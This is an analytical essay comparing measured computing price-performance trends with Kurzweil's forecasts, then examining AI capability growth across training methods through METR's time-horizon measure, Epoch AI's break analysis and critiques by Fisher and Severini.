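| AI Impacts | Fast desktop processors, to 2017 | 3.7 years | 42-fold |

Over twenty years, a doubling time of two and a half years, near the middle of these estimates, gives eight doublings, or a factor of 256. Yearly doubling gives twenty doublings, or a factor of just over a million. The two forecasts end up differing by a factor of about 4,000 (2²⁰/2⁸ = 4,096), although they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data for the first year or two.

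The slowest rates come from a 2017 check by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, described in *Recent trend in the cost of computing*. Grace found that computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but that the same drop was now taking more like twelve. Her two sources were PassMark, a collection of test results from real computers, and the theoretical speed of graphics processors. The graphics processor figures implied a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years. She thought the slowdown was probably real, although her figures didn't join up well with earlier series.

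Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* has the best recent data. It divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent. It grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. A measurement made in the summer of 2024 would therefore have shown a near-stall. Average growth is much the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 performs 37 times as much computation per dollar as its 2016 chip, the P100, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

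Kurzweil's 2024 chart shows faster growth, but still well below what he forecast in 2001. He reports that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out, and gives a doubling time of sixteen months. His 2001 formula implied an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

Computing power per dollar is also below the level Kurzweil forecast. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he says that the latest machine on the chart, a Google computer, performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2001 money, or roughly a ninetieth of the 2 × 10¹⁶ he forecast. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* also finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude in Kurzweil's own data.

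He has since quoted a higher figure, half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. Epoch AI's data support a number of that size for the best chip, Google's TPU v6e, which performs about 450 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar, based on what Google pays to have it made. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 performed about 175 billion. The 2001 formula predicted 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 by then. After adjusting for inflation, the best chip was about 120 times below the forecast and the average chip about 300 times below.

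Kurzweil could reply that with exponential growth, a large error in level amounts to a small error in time. His formula passed the level of the 2023 machine in late 2017, so the machine came five or six years later than he predicted. This is a fair defence of a forecast made 22 years ahead. But the delay keeps growing, because his curve gets steeper and the measured trend doesn't.

He also describes the trend differently now. In 2001 he was struck that the points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart. In 2024 he called the line "roughly straight" in the book and "an absolute straight line" in the interview. The new chart starts in 1939 and leaves out the slow early decades, but the recent doubling time is also longer than the one year he reported in 2001.

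### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, but nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. At a price of $30,000, that is 2.2 billion 32-bit or 66 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar. A series that starts with 32-bit numbers and ends with 8-bit ones therefore includes a large gain that does not make 32-bit programs any faster.

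Analysts handle differences in numerical precision in different ways. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit precision throughout. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measures 16-bit operations and treats shorter formats as an additional gain. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

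Whether the work can run in parallel matters just as much. AI Impacts' PassMark series covers ordinary processors, which run all kinds of programs. Their performance on a single task grew by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years before slowing in the early 2000s. Since then, neural network training has sped up much more than old accounting programs have, because it can run in parallel.

The price of computing also depends on which chip is chosen and whether it is bought or rented. A gaming graphics card that cost $270 in 2023 could perform about 80 billion 32-bit operations per second per dollar, roughly 36 times as many as the H100. Data centres still bought the H100 because it has far more memory, connects quickly to other chips, and is much faster in shorter number formats. Rental prices also cover electricity, cooling and the owner's profit. Renting an H100 continuously for four years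 at $2 an hour would cost $70,000, more than twice its purchase price, but a researcher who needs it for a month would pay about $1,500.

Some series follow record-setting machines, and others follow typical ones. Jurvetson says that thousands of machines lie below the line on his chart, including everything Intel made in the previous 15 years. Blok tracked what shoppers found in Canadian stores. By January 2021, his estimated doubling time for processor and motherboard speed per dollar was 1,564 months, with an error margin more than three times as large, so he could detect no improvement. Memory per dollar was doubling every four and a half years, and hard-disk capacity per dollar was falling.

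Kurzweil's claim is about the best technology available, so it is reasonable to test it against records. But his chart no longer describes the computer on most people's desks, which it roughly did in 2001.

### Cheaper chips and more chips

The world's total computing power has grown much faster than performance per dollar, because buyers have also spent far more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is faster than Kurzweil predicted for price-performance, but performance per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.49 a year. Spending must have grown by nearly 70 per cent a year to account for the rest.

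The role of money is even larger over a slightly longer period. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold. If spending kept growing at that pace, it would exceed US GDP in about five years.

Money also explains why Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. He predicted that they would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, and they did so in 2012 or 2013. Governments could buy bigger machines when the chips fell behind schedule, but a forecast of what $1,000 will buy holds spending fixed.

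The cost of a particular result can fall faster than either hardware measure suggests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The paper attributes this to better algorithms and economic forces as well as hardware, so the decline isn't evidence that chips improved at that rate.

### Could growth accelerate again?

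Defenders of superexponential growth argue that recent estimates cover only one technology in its later years. If graphics processors follow an S-curve, a series that covers only the years when they dominated will show a slowdown, and a new paradigm could return growth to the longer trend. An earlier new paradigm, vacuum tubes, did speed up growth in the 1940s.

Physical limits also leave a lot of room for improvement. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature requires at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is known as Landauer's limit. An H100 uses about a hundred million times as much energy for each 8-bit operation. Each operation involves many bits, and reliable circuits need a wide safety margin, so the usable gap is much smaller, but it is probably still large enough for many doublings of energy efficiency.

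Prices could fall quickly as well. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, partly because Google pays manufacturing cost while Nvidia's customers also pay a large profit margin. Stronger competition could lower prices by reducing that margin, but this gain could not be repeated, and even a 2.5-fold improvement is only about 1.3 doublings.

The same problem affects most of the gains that Dally listed. Designers have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones for some AI work, so they can halve the length only twice more, to a single bit. The gains from specialisation also run out as chips come to do little except the required arithmetic. Further growth then depends on manufacturing, and Hennessy shows that the time between new chip generations is getting longer. He also notes that the industry gave up its roadmap about ten years ago because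 it had become too hard.

To return to Kurzweil's 2001 curve by 2030, chips would have to improve more than 3,000-fold on the best of late 2025 in about four years, doubling every four months. In Nordhaus's data, performance per dollar grew fastest between 1985 and 1995, when it doubled about every eleven months. A new paradigm might still speed up growth from the present level, but there is no sign of this in the data since 2001. Jurvetson's advice to assume another twenty years of the trend is easier to defend if he means steady exponential growth.

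### Scoring the forecasts

**The trend survived for work that runs in parallel.** From 1985 to 2001, the cost of computing power halved roughly every year. Under the fair test proposed earlier, a successor must restore at least half of that rate. AI chips have kept about 60 per cent of it, or a little under half with a fixed number format. Ordinary desktop processors kept only about 27 per cent on AI Impacts' figures, which is just above the level that counts as a stall, and they fall below that level on Blok's later data.

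Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was about 90 times too high, judged by his own data. Starting from his formula's value for 2001 and doubling it every 18 months, the rate often attributed to Moore's law, would have given a forecast within a factor of two. He correctly predicted that growth would continue for more than two decades, but his forecast was too high because he assumed that growth would keep accelerating.

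The 'sixth paradigm' Kurzweil named as the successor to Moore's law didn't arrive, and Moore's law didn't end when he expected. Our World in Data's *Moore's Law* shows that transistor counts have kept doubling about every two years for more than half a century. The first products made with extreme ultraviolet lithography went on sale in 2019, the year by which Kurzweil expected lithography to be exhausted. Because he underestimated the fifth paradigm and overestimated the sixth, his errors partly cancelled out in his forecast for computation as a whole.

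The integrated circuit is still the dominant technology, so the past 25 years haven't tested whether a successor arrives when it stalls. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s will provide another check on the rate of improvement. To meet that forecast by the end of 2032, the best chips will have to double their performance per dollar every year from 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, they would reach the forecast level around 2037.

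## AI capability trends across changes of training method

Computing hardware has stayed within one paradigm since 2001, but AI developers have changed how they train their models at least twice since 2020. Forecasters often apply Kurzweil's argument to these training methods. They expect that when one method stops producing gains, researchers will find another, so AI will keep improving at the usual rate. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument. According to Fisher and Severini, he argued in 1983 that people could be surer of the coming "Singularity", a radical transformation brought about by technology, than of the technical process behind it, which he considered "not important".

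### From predicting text to finishing tasks

In the first method, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. In the second method, reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning on a problem with a known answer, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to a correct result. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this type, o1, in September 2024. Developers then used similar rewards to train models as agents on long tasks, such as repairing a program, that require running commands, reading the results and correcting mistakes.

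In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that there was no wall. Sutskever made his remark two months after o1's release, so it wasn't an advance forecast of a successor to pre-training.

Others had made such forecasts earlier. Noam Brown, who had built poker-playing programs that got much stronger when they could think for longer, joined OpenAI in July 2023 to look for a general version of that technique. He said that if it worked, language models might one day be 1,000 times better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that models would learn to reason for much longer and to work as agents. Both men had a specific candidate in mind, as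 Bell Laboratories did in its search for an electronic switch. Their success is evidence that insiders can sometimes foresee the next method, a more modest claim than Vinge's.

More pre-training still improved models, but reinforcement learning helped much more on difficult mathematics problems. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, which relied mainly on pre-training. It solved 37 per cent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 9 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4o. The small reasoning model o3-mini, trained with reinforcement learning, solved 87 per cent.

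Reinforcement learning also depends on pre-training. When the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it to a large pre-trained model, the model's score on the same competition rose from 16 to 71 per cent. A smaller pre-trained model reached only 47 per cent with similar training. Reinforcement learning therefore adds to pre-training rather than replacing it, much as chipmakers extended optical lithography by putting water under the lens. Agent training is hardly a separate method, since it uses reinforcement learning on longer tasks. This history could be said to contain two changes of method, one or none, depending on how different a method must be to count as new.

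### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress across these methods comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest was a multiple-choice question that takes a person a few seconds, and the longest took many hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then had 13 AI models attempt each one about eight times. For each model they fitted a curve equivalent to

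P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Its success rate reached 80 per cent only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. A model with that β completes 9 per cent of tasks ten times as long as its horizon.

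The horizon measures how difficult a task is for a person new to the project, not how long the AI works on it. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year at the first rate and 10 at the second.

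At the older rate, the best horizon would have grown from one hour in February 2025 to about 8 hours in November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer rate, it would grow from 27 hours to 167 hours by the autumn of 2027.

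Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of between 15 and 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by March, and that she thought her forecast was much too low. The estimate for that model was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to her original median, but the tasks had changed, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

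### Did the new method cause a break?

The table shows METR's estimates on the tasks it used in early 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came before the reasoning models, and the other four could write out long reasoning before answering.

| Model | Release | Horizon in minutes | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 3–10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
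| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The time horizon barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. It then grew twelvefold in nine months, doubling every 2.6 months. It doubled every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, almost exactly the rate METR reported a year later. This looks like a jump when the second training method arrived, followed by faster growth than under the first.

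Part of the jump from 5 minutes to 60 may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A steadily improving model will therefore pass through that range quickly, and most of the jump lies within it. Some of the growth also came before the reasoning models. In METR's first estimates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 without special training in long reasoning, had a horizon of about 18 minutes, twice that of GPT-4o.

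Fithian's result can't explain the fast growth since then, because above 30 minutes the scale behaves roughly as METR assumed. If reinforcement learning had given only a one-time boost, the doubling time should have returned to about seven months, but it had not by November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in the trend on four measures: METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, WeirdML (a test of unusual programming problems), and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well they predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

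That curve had an advantage because the researchers already knew that reasoning models had mattered. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well, so the data are not enough to establish whether there was a sudden break. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with a century of information technology. But a single constant rate fits the three measures badly. Anyone who had expected the old rate to continue would have underestimated the progress that followed, as with the arrival of vacuum tubes in the 1940s.

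Progress may since have sped up again without a new training method. METR studied Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that scores on the company's internal capability index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR put the broader speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times and thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of it (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), but it had no decisive evidence of the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). If METR is right, this is an example of Kurzweil's feedback through better tools, which needs no change of paradigm.

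### Tasks that suit the training

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and METR's original tasks all have automatic scoring. Automatic scoring therefore makes tasks easier both to measure and to train on. Progress on such tasks could speed up when developers adopt reinforcement learning, even if progress in other abilities does not.

WeirdML, the fourth of Epoch AI's measures, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

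In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Models also did poorly on open-ended tasks in METR's November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

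These results are stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. A paper's rejection does not measure the rate of progress, and a pass-or-fail verdict can hide steady improvement below the pass mark. Earlier evidence suggested that the gap was constant. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 per cent, but success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier halves. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

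METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond software development, to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises the result as similar exponential trends, with very different time horizons in each area. So the growth isn't limited to programming, though existing benchmarks in any field tend to have checkable answers.

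Data from inside AI companies would be a better test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. If that continues, the delay will grow. Four months is a short time to measure a trend, though, and the tasks that employees choose to give an AI can change.

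The choice of tasks affects the measured rate even within software. In January 2026 METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, without any new models. METR said the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Errors in the measure of how long tasks take humans seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handles these errors and found the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves were less certain.

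### A view of history

Fisher and Severini argue that predictions of continued AI progress rest more on a view of history than on technical findings. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match human abilities and remake society, and skeptics. Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable, and weak ones consider it likely. Even the weaker view requires believing that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the distant past is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Fisher and Severini maintain that science can't prove any of these beliefs.

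For the third, they compare the pace of innovations with the pace of the bottlenecks that hold them up. If innovations come faster, growth accelerates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks come faster, it stagnates. In this scheme, a new training method is an innovation and the difficulty of judging open-ended work is a bottleneck. But they propose no way to measure innovations or bottlenecks, so the scheme describes what people disagree about without helping to predict the outcome.

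They also doubt that expert surveys strengthen the case for the weaker view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on such surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Only 31 per cent of the people approached for the more recent survey replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's authors. People who already expected human-level AI may have been more willing to answer.

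Forecasters can reply that their claims are now specific enough to test. Cotra's prediction had a measure, a date and a range of probabilities. METR defends its exponential trend by arguing that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because early data can't show where a ceiling would be, a problem Modis's fits also had. That limit on early data also means METR's fit can't rule out a ceiling.

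Fisher and Severini are right about the long run, since a few years of results can't show that researchers will always find another method. Their argument is weaker for forecasts of a year or two, because METR's data can contradict those. The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the sceptics they cite, also made a testable claim in 2024. He argued that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, AI will have to learn from what people do, and so won't outperform them. Reinforcement learning avoids that limit when a program can check the answer. METR's November results suggest that it has not yet avoided it for work that depends on judgement.

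Fisher and Severini add that belief in continued progress can help bring it about, because companies and governments that expect powerful AI compete to build it first. This competition may well produce the next training method sooner, though in the chip industry some successor technologies arrived late despite a shared roadmap.
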